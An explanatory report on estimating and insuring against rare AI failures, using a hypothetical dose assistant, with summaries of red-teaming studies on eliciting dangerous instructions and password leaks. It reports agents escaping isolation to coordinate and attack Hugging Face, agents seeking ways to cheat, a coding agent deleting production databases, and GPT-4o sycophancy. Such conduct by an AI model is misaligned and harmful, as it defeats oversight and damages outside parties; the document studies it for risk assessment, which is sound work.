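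The justification comes from extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood. Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line for high scores, so Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher ones.

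To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 chemical and biological substances, all designed to get dangerous instructions out of Claude models. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries and compared them with the results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. In their misuse tests, forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time.

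A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. In the 72% setting, the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, although most of the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. When the researchers worked from 1,000 queries, forecasts of the chance of at least one failure had an average error of 1.3 on the same scale, a factor of about 20.

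The researchers also tested a less artificial case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote full answers and they counted how many contained a key word from the dangerous instructions. Their forecasts of whether any query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases. In another experiment, they used the method to forecast how strongly setup instructions with different wording would push a model towards certain multiple-choice answers, such as resisting being switched off. The average error was 5 percentage points.

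### Later tests of the rare-event method

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) supports the general approach. The researchers took 309 harmful requests in 25 paraphrases each and used 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries to forecast the worst case among the rest. The forecasts were reliable at several levels of harmfulness, but the test was fairly easy. The random split put paraphrases of the same request on both sides, and the remaining set was little more than twice as large as the sample used to forecast it.

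Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got a much less favourable result. They measured the probability that a model's reply to a WildChat prompt labelled "toxic" would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of more than 60. A change in users' behaviour can't explain this error, because the researchers randomly split a single set of prompts into a test set of 250 and a "deployment" set of 2,050.

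The forecast can come out too low for two reasons. First, the scores may not follow a straight line. If they rise increasingly fast towards the extreme, a line through the test scores will pass below the worst cases. Second, the deployment may contain a kind of query that is too rare to appear in the test. In one experiment, a model was told to keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts used specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The attacks followed a different line from the ordinary prompts, so a line fitted to the test set usually missed them.

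A better forecasting method cannot fix the second problem if the common queries reveal nothing about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its worst failures fall where the simple line predicts. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment and by a factor of 14 in a navigation game with hidden risks. When they left out a safeguard against increasing the risk, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. With the safeguard in place, the risk fell too. So far they have done this only with models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

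Two other papers from 2026 try to measure rare failures directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare events and suggests using these estimates as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) reach rare events in stages. For example, they might take the worst tenth of a sample of prompts, generate variations that are at least as bad, take the worst tenth of those, and so on. Six such steps lead to an event with a probability of one in a million, without the need to run a million prompts. They applied this method to models that produce excessively long or repetitive answers and obtained estimates with as few as 200 runs.

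The probability the researchers obtain has an exact meaning, but it applies only to an artificial collection of prompts that they generate mathematically, and it changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently. They say readers should not take their figures as estimates of how often the behaviour happens in real use.

### The assumption behind every forecast

All of these methods assume that future use will resemble the use the developer sampled. Jones and colleagues studied only growth in the number of queries and left changes in query content for later work. They note that attackers adapt their queries to the model and that people find new uses for models as they improve. A developer can check the assumption only against past use.

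Forecasts of average failure rates stay fairly accurate when conversations change moderately. In OpenAI's study, changes in the conversations from one model to the next caused much smaller errors than flaws in the simulation did. But failure rates typically varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than they did between successive models. OpenAI's changes to its instructions to the model during that time may explain part of this weekly variation. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling from the most recent weeks, and they warn against treating their results as evidence about what will happen when a new model can do things that the old one couldn't.

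Forecasts of rare events are much more sensitive to differences between test and deployment queries. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when two sets of queries are very similar by standard measures, their worst cases can be arbitrarily far apart if there are enough queries. In the password experiment, the squared error of the original model's forecast rose from about 3 to 14 when they took the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types.

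The dose assistant's failure rate could rise without any attacker if nurses who find it reliable for common drugs start asking more often about rare ones. If the pharmacist keeps checking a random sample of answers after release, the company will notice the increase, but only after some nurses have received the additional wrong answers.

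## When does a known failure rate mislead about the total harm?

Suppose the pharmacist has correctly measured the dose assistant's failure rate as 1 in 1,000. Over a million answers, the company can expect 1,000 wrong doses. If the failures are independent, meaning that one wrong answer makes another neither more nor less likely, the actual number will probably be close to 1,000. If failures come in clusters, the total in any particular year can be far from the average, even when the average is correct.

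### What a small correlation does to a total

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a total typically strays from its expected value. An answer that fails with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), or about 0.001 here. The variances of independent answers add up, so a million answers have a variance of about 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 32. In 95% of such batches, the company would count between about 940 and 1,060 wrong doses.

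If the answers are correlated, each pair of answers also adds to the variance. The addition equals the correlation between the two answers times the variance of a single answer. A million answers make nearly a trillion pairs, counting each pair in both orders, so tiny additions become a very large one. For n answers, the variance of the total is

n × p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × correlation).

With a correlation of only 0.01, the last factor is about 10,000, so the standard deviation rises a hundredfold to about 3,160. That is more than three times the expected number of failures.

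Even a correlation of 0.01 between errors means that once one answer is wrong, the chance that another is wrong rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Suppose the assistant gives a million answers a year. In ten years out of eleven it makes no errors, and in the eleventh a fault raises its failure rate to 1.1% and it gives 11,000 wrong doses. The correlation is then 0.01 and the average is 1,000 wrong doses a year, but no single year has a total near 1,000.

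Greater volume doesn't make the total more predictable either if failures are correlated. If failures are independent, the standard deviation falls from about 3% of the expected total at a million answers to 0.3% at 100 million. With a correlation of 0.01, it stays at about 316% however many answers the assistant gives.

### Why copies of one model fail together

Failures cluster when something that all the copies share changes, or when many users run into the same flaw at once. Sampling does not cause this clustering, because the decoder draws new random numbers for every answer. If the model and its instructions stay fixed and nurses choose their questions independently from a stable mix, the wrong answers will be independent, even though every nurse uses the same model.

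For example, a shortage of one antibiotic might make hundreds of hospitals switch to a substitute in the same week. If the assistant is systematically wrong about the substitute's dose, it will give the same wrong dose everywhere. Several hundred pharmacists working separately would probably make different mistakes, although some might rely on the same faulty reference book.

A developer can also introduce a shared flaw. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked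 it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Not every reply was sycophantic, and OpenAI published no rate, but the update changed the behaviour distribution for everyone who used the new version, so any rate measured on the old version no longer applied to them. Because users shared one model, OpenAI could also repair it quickly. It changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and then restored the old version in about 24 hours.

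### Do different models make different mistakes?

The company could try to avoid shared flaws by asking models from several developers and taking the majority answer. This works well only if the models err on different questions, or at least choose different wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether this happens on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

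When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random picks. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so a hospital that bought the two best models on the market might get less protection than it expected.

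*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in 15 models. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market in which ten agents running on the same model bet on questions. The errors of any two agents had a correlation of about 0.68. By the variance formula, the variance of the ten agents' combined error is 1 + 9 × 0.68, or about 7.1, times what it would be if they were independent, so together they are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

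Some of these correlations are less damning than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. But forecasters who share no knowledge can also have correlated errors, because they are forecasting the same events. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement the analyst expects from independent models. Jo made the excess almost disappear by changing that baseline. Assuming that models pick at random sets a low baseline for exam questions, because exam writers make some wrong options tempting.

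Jo's objection matters to anyone who wants to attribute the agreement to similar training data or methods. It matters less to the hospital, because three models that give the same tempting wrong answer will outvote a correct one regardless of why they agree.

Shared errors can also distort the measured failure rate when a model does the checking. Kim and colleagues found that a grading model tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. If the pharmacist let a model do the checking, the count of wrong doses could be too low.

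### Agents that influence one another

Copies that act in the world can also affect one another directly. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills, each meant to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. They had so many records that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and their data was missing some activity.

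Suppose a tester had run such agents one at a time and found that 1 in 10,000 attacked an outside company. Among 20,000 independent agents, the tester would expect two attackers, with about a 1 in 20,000 chance of ten or more. Seven hundred would be practically impossible. But the agents were not independent. Many of those that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they shared a problem even before they made contact. Once they could communicate, one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did next.

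METR also found that the agents together did things that none could have done alone, partly because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. Tests of single agents could therefore have underestimated the severity of the harm as well as its frequency. It is also unclear what a failure rate should count here, since the records contain about 700 agents that misbehaved but only one attack on Hugging Face.

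### Rare failures with and without a limit on the loss

An average can mislead even when failures are independent. Suppose people use each of two systems 100 million times a year. One fails once in 1,000 uses, and each failure costs $1,000. The other fails once in a billion uses, and each failure costs $1 billion. Both have an expected cost of $100 million a year.

The frequent failures will cost almost exactly $100 million every year, so the owner can budget for them. The rare failure will cost nothing in about nine years out of ten and at least $1 billion in the other. A company with $500 million in reserve would seem well covered against an average cost of $100 million a year, but the rare failure would bankrupt it.

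The average is also much harder to estimate for the rare failure. Ordinary use produces 100,000 of the small failures a year, so their frequency and cost are easy to measure. By the rule of three, the developer would need about three billion uses without the billion-dollar failure to be 95% confident that it happens no more than once in a billion uses. The developer would still be guessing at its cost, and if the true cost were $10 billion, the average would be ten times as high.

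A single wrong dose can kill at most one patient, so the main danger from the dose assistant is that it repeats an error across many hospitals. A system that could edit the dosing database of a whole hospital group might harm thousands of patients with a single error, even if it erred less often. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that a coding agent at PocketOS Software used valid credentials to delete the company's production databases and backups in nine seconds.

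### How insurers treat AI failures

Insurers depend on statistical predictability. A fire insurer doesn't need to know which houses will burn down, as long as the houses it insures aren't all in the same street.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that use AI, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. It expects claims of $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will receive close to 100 claims every year. If all the companies use one model and the loss comes from a defect in it, the insurer will usually receive no claims, but about once a century it will receive 10,000 and owe $10 billion. The expected cost is the same in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs access to capital worth 100 times its expected yearly claims, and few customers would pay for that.

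Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has made the same point about real insurers. Infosecurity Magazine reports Aon's view that the industry can absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They coded eight products as covering hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), because individual errors are fairly independent and a policy can cap the payout. They found no public product that covers one model's failure across many policyholders at once. Their evidence is mostly insurers' public descriptions, so it doesn't show what an insurer would pay.

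Munich Re, a large reinsurer, sells a policy against errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Its executive Michael von Gablenz says in Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* that even the best model "will always have a probability of making mistakes". The insurer can accept that risk because it prices the probability and caps the loss. According to Marketing AI Institute, Chubb reportedly also covers some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents, in which one model's failure affects many clients.

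Three other insurers, AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley, asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, a summary of a November 2025 Financial Times report. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes a standard form, available since January 2026, that removes injuries caused by generative AI from general liability cover. If the dose assistant's company had a policy with that exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay for a patient's injury, though another policy might cover it.

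These exclusions are weaker evidence about correlation than the limits and carve-outs in policies that do cover AI, because insurers have other reasons for caution. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they have little claims data and often can't see which models a client uses or how carefully it supervises them. AIG has also said it has no current plans to apply the exclusion it filed.

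CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that there is no stable average loss either. It cites losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a false statement by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. CSIS attributes both to a system confidently generating false content, but the settlement was over copyright, so the comparison exaggerates how much losses from a single type of failure vary.

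When losses have been too large and too closely linked for private insurers, governments have sometimes covered the part above a certain amount. The United States did this for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and CSIS recommends preparing a similar scheme for AI. It acknowledges that the nuclear scheme covers only about a hundred reactors in known locations, which are much easier to identify and monitor than the users of AI.

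A cheaper measure is for each customer to use more than one model provider, which Leung and colleagues expect to become common before reinsurance pools or a government scheme. This would protect the dose assistant's company against a bad update like GPT-4o's, because one developer's update doesn't change another's model. It would help less when both models give the same plausible wrong answer.

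## Can the chance of failure be forecast for one particular output?

An insurer can use a model's average error rate, but a nurse has to decide whether to trust a particular answer. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly, with 99% accuracy on the easy nine-tenths and 59% on the rest. Out of 1,000 questions, it gets 9 of the 900 easy ones wrong and 41 of the 100 hard ones. Someone who can tell the hard questions from the easy ones can find 41 of the 50 errors by checking only the answers to the 100 hard questions, although she can't say in advance which of those answers are wrong.

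Knowing the type of question gives her a better forecast for a single answer than the 95% average does. But she would face both practical and mathematical obstacles if she tried to keep dividing the questions into finer groups until every answer had its own accurate probability.

### Calibration

Forecasters are calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, a forecaster who gives each answer a 95% chance of being right is calibrated. A forecaster who gives 99% to answers on easy questions and 59% to answers on hard ones is also calibrated, as is one with perfect foresight, who gives 100% to the 950 right answers and 0% to the 50 wrong ones.

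Two other measures distinguish these forecasters. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

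| Forecast that the answer is right | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 95% for every answer | 0.048 | 0.50 |
| 99% if the question is easy, 59% if it is hard | 0.033 | 0.88 |
| 100% for right answers, 0% for wrong ones | 0 | 1 |

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) shows that a forecast can be calibrated but useless. In a place where it rains every second day, a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every evening is calibrated overall. She is not calibrated on the odd-numbered days, because it rains on all of them or none of them. Dawid proposes a stricter test, in which forecasts must be calibrated on every set of days that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. By this test, a forecast that every answer has a 95% chance of being correct fails if the forecaster can recognise hard questions, which the system gets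 wrong more often.

### Which group does an answer belong to?

Suppose a nurse asks the dose assistant about a rare antibiotic for a child. The company's records might show wrong doses in 91 of every 10,000 answers about rare drugs, 20 of every 10,000 about children and 5 of every 10,000 about antibiotics. All three rates can be correct, and the answer the nurse receives belongs to all three groups. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group's rate to use the reference-class problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) describes it in medicine, where valid methods that use different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks.

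The company could look only at answers about rare antibiotics for children, but it may have checked just a dozen of those. Even if all twelve were correct, the failure rate could still be over 20%. Dawid illustrates the problem with the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. Each further fact about Sam shrinks the group of people who match him, until only Sam is left.

Dawid concludes that a risk for one individual is always relative to the information somebody uses. He writes that "there are no such things" as "objective" individual risks for a forecast to match. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass his strict test, their forecasts must converge as the number of cases grows. But either forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of cases and still pass, so the result doesn't fix the probability for any one case. There is also no general procedure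 that always produces forecasts good enough to pass.

A language model, unlike Sam, can be tested repeatedly on the same question, so the company can estimate each question's elicitation probability. That probability is a much better candidate for "the" risk of an answer than any figure for Sam. But the estimate requires someone who knows the right dose, and once the dose is known, the nurse no longer needs the assistant. The risk also depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who knew the seed and had already run the model would put the chance of a wrong dose at 0 or 1. Similarly, Dawid says that a coin toss might be perfectly predictable given enough detail about the coin, the thumb and the air.

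### Forecasts that nobody can refute

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask what a probability for one person can mean if nobody else has the same data. Their answer doesn't require true individual probabilities. Suppose a medical board has two versions of a set of patient files, each file recording whether the patient survived for five years. The outcomes are real in one version, while in the other a computer has drawn each outcome at random, using the probability that a prediction program gave for that patient. If no test available to the board can tell the two versions apart, the program's probabilities are as good a model of the world as the board could ask for.

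The researchers fix a set of tests and a tolerance ε. A program passes if, for every test in the set, the chance of a "yes" result differs by at most ε between files with real outcomes and files with simulated ones.

The requirement becomes stricter as the auditors get more access. If they see each prediction beside the outcome, passing is roughly equivalent to being calibrated within each of many groups at once. Forecasts of the dose assistant's errors would have to be calibrated for rare drugs, for children, for short questions and for whatever overlapping groups the auditors choose to test. If the auditors can also submit their own patients or read the program's code, the researchers show that, under plausible assumptions about which computations are hard, a program may have to be far more complex to pass. They see this as scientific support for letting auditors query risk-prediction tools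 directly, since a record of past predictions allows only weaker tests.

The approach also explains how a forecast can be sound when nothing is random. Suppose half of all people are certain to have some outcome and the other half are certain not to, but no feasible computation can tell who is who. Then 50% for everybody is the best forecast anyone can make, and nobody can refute it. For a dose assistant with a fixed seed, a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure may also be the best available forecast for a question nobody has tried.

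### An average guarantee and why it can't become an individual one

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns any prediction into a range with a guaranteed success rate. Suppose a doctor has a program that predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. She tests it on 99 patients whose data were not used to build it, and ranks the 99 errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th smallest error is 4 points, her range for each new patient is the program's prediction plus or minus 4 points.

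If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the program's error for him is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case his true result lies inside the range. The guarantee holds however bad the program is and whatever the population looks like, although a bad program produces wide ranges.

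The 95% is an average over patients. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for everyone else. If those patients made up 5% of the population, the ranges could fail for all of them and still meet the guarantee. Each patient would prefer a 95% chance given his own characteristics. Writing x for the characteristics, Y for the true result, C(x) for the range and α for the permitted failure rate (here 5%), the stronger guarantee is

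P(Y is in C(x), given characteristics x) ≥ 1 − α, for every possible population and almost every x.

Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, proved earlier by other researchers, that rules this out. If a method satisfies the stronger guarantee, then for every possible population the expected length of C(x) is infinite at almost every x, except values of x that have a positive probability of occurring exactly. A method can meet the guarantee trivially by giving the range "any number at all" 95% of the time and an empty range otherwise, and the theorem implies that no method can do usefully better.

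This is because the method has to work for every possible population, including strange ones. If the characteristics include enough detail, no earlier patient had exactly this patient's values, so the data can't rule out that patients with these values react completely differently from everyone who resembles them. A method that allows for that has to allow for any result. The exception covers values that recur, because the doctor can learn about those from earlier patients who had them. Similarly, the company can test a question that nurses keep asking in exactly the same words, but not a long question that nobody has asked before.

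A weaker promise fares little better. Suppose the doctor wants 95% success in every group that makes up at least a tenth of her patients, however anyone might define the group. One way to get it is to use ranges that succeed for 99.5% of all patients. Even if every failure fell within a single tenth, that tenth would have a failure rate of only 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that nothing much better exists. For a minimum group size δ, and a population in which no exact value of x has a positive probability, the average length of the ranges must be at least the smallest value, as c varies from 0 to 1, of

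(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ),

where L(q) is the shortest average length that could achieve a success rate of q overall if the doctor knew the population perfectly. With α at 5% and δ at a tenth, the ranges must on average be at least 95% as long as the best ones with 99.5% success overall. If the errors follow a bell curve, 99.5% ranges are about 43% longer than 95% ranges, and smaller groups make the cost worse.

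The doctor can get a useful guarantee if she names the groups beforehand, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35, and has enough patients in each. More generally, Barber and colleagues show that the collection of groups has to be simple compared with the amount of data.

The obstacle to predicting a number in the blood-pressure example also applies to predicting the chance of failure. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, a question's failure rate is its average result. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists several later proofs of similar limits on inferring the average or median result for a given input.

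Individual forecasts are still possible, but they rest on an assumption, usually that similar cases have similar results. For language models, that assumption is sometimes doubtful. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that some agents succeeded noticeably less often when an instruction was rephrased without changing its meaning, while others were hardly affected.

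### Detectors of invented facts

Developers already score individual answers without such guarantees. Many of their tools check for hallucinations, and most score an answer after the model has written it but before anyone relies on it. These scores don't predict what the model will do in each case, but they may come early enough to protect a patient.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, which included trivia, summaries, mathematics, computer code and the use of tools. They sort the detectors by how much access each needs:

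- Some need only the text. They ask the model how sure it is, or generate several answers and measure how much they disagree.
- Others also use the probabilities that the model gave its tokens. One of these, semantic entropy, groups several answers by meaning and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups.
- A third kind needs the numbers inside the network while it generates text, which outsiders can't get for most commercial models.

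Li and colleagues found that a detector's performance depends on the task and the model. Access to the network's internal numbers raised the best achievable performance but did not reliably make detectors better. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled which answers were hallucinations, so its mistakes affect all the scores.

*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) shows how much the choice of model can matter. It tested four detectors on two small models, each answering 200 trivia questions, and reports these AUROC scores:

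| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in wording between several answers | 0.836 | 0.873 |
| Contradictions between several answers | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| Gap between the most likely tokens | 0.718 | 0.887 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 0.892 |

Semantic entropy ranked last on one model and first on the other. The order within each column is uncertain because these small models got only 6% and 2.5% of the questions right, so each score depends on 5 to 12 correct answers.

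Detectors that use a network's internal numbers have scored higher. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a simple statistical classifier scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on three datasets with three mid-sized open models. The paper chose the best layer of the network separately for each model and dataset, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do a little worse. A detector can also score well by recognising style, if the false answers in a dataset are written in a different style from the true ones. *PARALLAX* (2026) therefore compares each score above 0.85 with the score a program gets from the surface text alone, and treats a gap of less than 0.05 as a warning sign.

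### How sure a model says it is

Most users can't see token probabilities or internal numbers, but they can ask a model how confident it is. The answers vary widely in quality. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than a calibrated guesser would have. Two models scored better than the human tester, though one person is a weak standard of comparison. Scores were generally better for larger models and longer reasoning, but not always for newer models.

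The confidence that small models state is often uninformative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Larger models' confidence can be uninformative too. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models judged which text a teenager had written. For five of them, stated confidence was unrelated to being right, or was higher when they were wrong. The task is unusual, so the result is weak evidence about drug doses, but it shows that a model's confidence may be informative on one kind of question and not on another.

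A developer can also ask for the forecast before the model answers. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, describes asking a model to estimate its chance of success on a question, then comparing the estimate with its accuracy over repeated attempts. This is the closest current practice comes to forecasting an elicitation probability. The paper also cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to improve their models, can make them more overconfident.

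### Agents that succeed on one run and fail on the next

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, the newest released in May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a flight. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so random sampling did not cause the variation between those models' attempts.

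The researchers measured consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on a task. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task.

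After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. The confidence scores had generally become better at separating successes from failures (measured by AUROC) on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models were worse than earlier ones.

The improvement on τ-bench started from a low level. The researchers tested whether each agent would do better if it skipped the tasks it was least confident about. For most agents, this worked no better than skipping tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 benefited modestly. On GAIA, most models had some ability to identify which tasks to skip, though that ability hadn't improved. The τ-bench results are also rather uncertain because they come from only 26 tasks.

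Better calibration alone doesn't necessarily help a user decide which results to check. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from its confidence which tasks it failed. The researchers tested agents on only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, so agents in other settings might do better or worse.

### Can the point of fabrication be calculated?

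Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue more boldly, in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, that a model's switch from accurate legal text to invented court cases has a deterministic component and happens at a "calculable" step. If this were true of real systems, a lawyer could find out in advance how far to trust a draft. They also draw conclusions about what lawyers should foresee, which belong in a discussion of the law.

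Their calculation uses a drastically simplified model with one attention head (the component that weighs earlier tokens when choosing the next), whereas real models have many. Its four kinds of token stand for plain facts, correct legal analysis, an unsettled legal question and a fabrication. The authors assign each kind a short list of numbers by hand. At each step, the model adds whichever kind best matches a weighted average of the text so far. Given a prompt with two fact tokens and two unsettled-question tokens, it produces two facts, six pieces of correct analysis and then a fabrication.

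The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't support the paper's explanation that the unsettled question is the main cause of the instability. If the two unsettled-question tokens are removed from the prompt, the same arithmetic produces a fabrication after only two pieces of correct analysis, so in this example the unsettled question delays the fabrication. The fabrication occurs because the chosen numbers make fabrication a better match for correct analysis than correct analysis is for itself. With those numbers, a long enough run of correct text must end in an invented case.

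The paper describes its model as a simplification and reports no test on a real system. Applying its formula to a real system would require knowing which numbers represent true statements and which represent false ones, and that is the problem detectors try to solve. Running a real model produces the text of a citation, but a lawyer still has to look up whether the case exists.

### Choosing which answers to check

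Developers and users can get a ranking of answers by risk, but how useful this ranking is depends heavily on how common errors are. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports detectors with about 93% accuracy on a test set in which half the answers were false, and notes that true and false answers are not evenly balanced in real use.

Suppose the dose assistant's company had a detector that flagged 93% of wrong doses and 7% of right ones. In 100,000 answers with 100 wrong doses, it would flag 93 wrong answers and 6,993 right ones. About 1 flag in 76 would be correct, so a nurse who treated each flag as proof of an error would nearly always be mistaken. But a pharmacist who checked the 7,086 flagged answers would find 93 of the 100 errors, compared with about 7 if she checked the same number chosen at random.

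The company can choose how many answers to flag by weighing the pharmacist's time against the harm a missed error might do. It could also send whole categories of question, such as those about rare drugs, to a pharmacist before the assistant answers. Dawid recommends a similar compromise when forecasters have too little data for very specific groups. They can base their forecasts on a few simple characteristics, which makes the forecasts less specific but easier to check against results.

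A detector that compares several answers to the same question will miss systematic errors, because the answers agree. The company needs a different check for these errors, such as comparing each dose with a published table.

Even with the detector in place, 7 wrong doses would reach nurses among 92,907 correct ones. If the company told the nurses it had screened every answer, they might have less reason to question those seven.

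## Does knowing the failure rate satisfy the knowledge condition?

The company that runs the dose assistant knows roughly how many wrong doses will reach nurses, but not which patients will receive them. Whether that satisfies the knowledge condition depends on whether responsibility requires knowing that a particular answer will do harm, that answers of its kind will harm somebody, or only that there is a risk of harm.

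Lawyers faced this problem long before language models existed, because builders and railway companies also know that their work will injure people they can't identify in advance.

### The driver and the builder

In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons contrasts two actors. A driver goes through an intersection, aware that her car is likely to hit a pedestrian. A builder goes ahead with a large construction project, confidently predicting that some workers will be injured. The driver has individualized knowledge, meaning knowledge that a particular act will very probably harm a particular person. The builder has statistical knowledge, meaning knowledge that an activity will very probably harm someone, without knowing whom or when.

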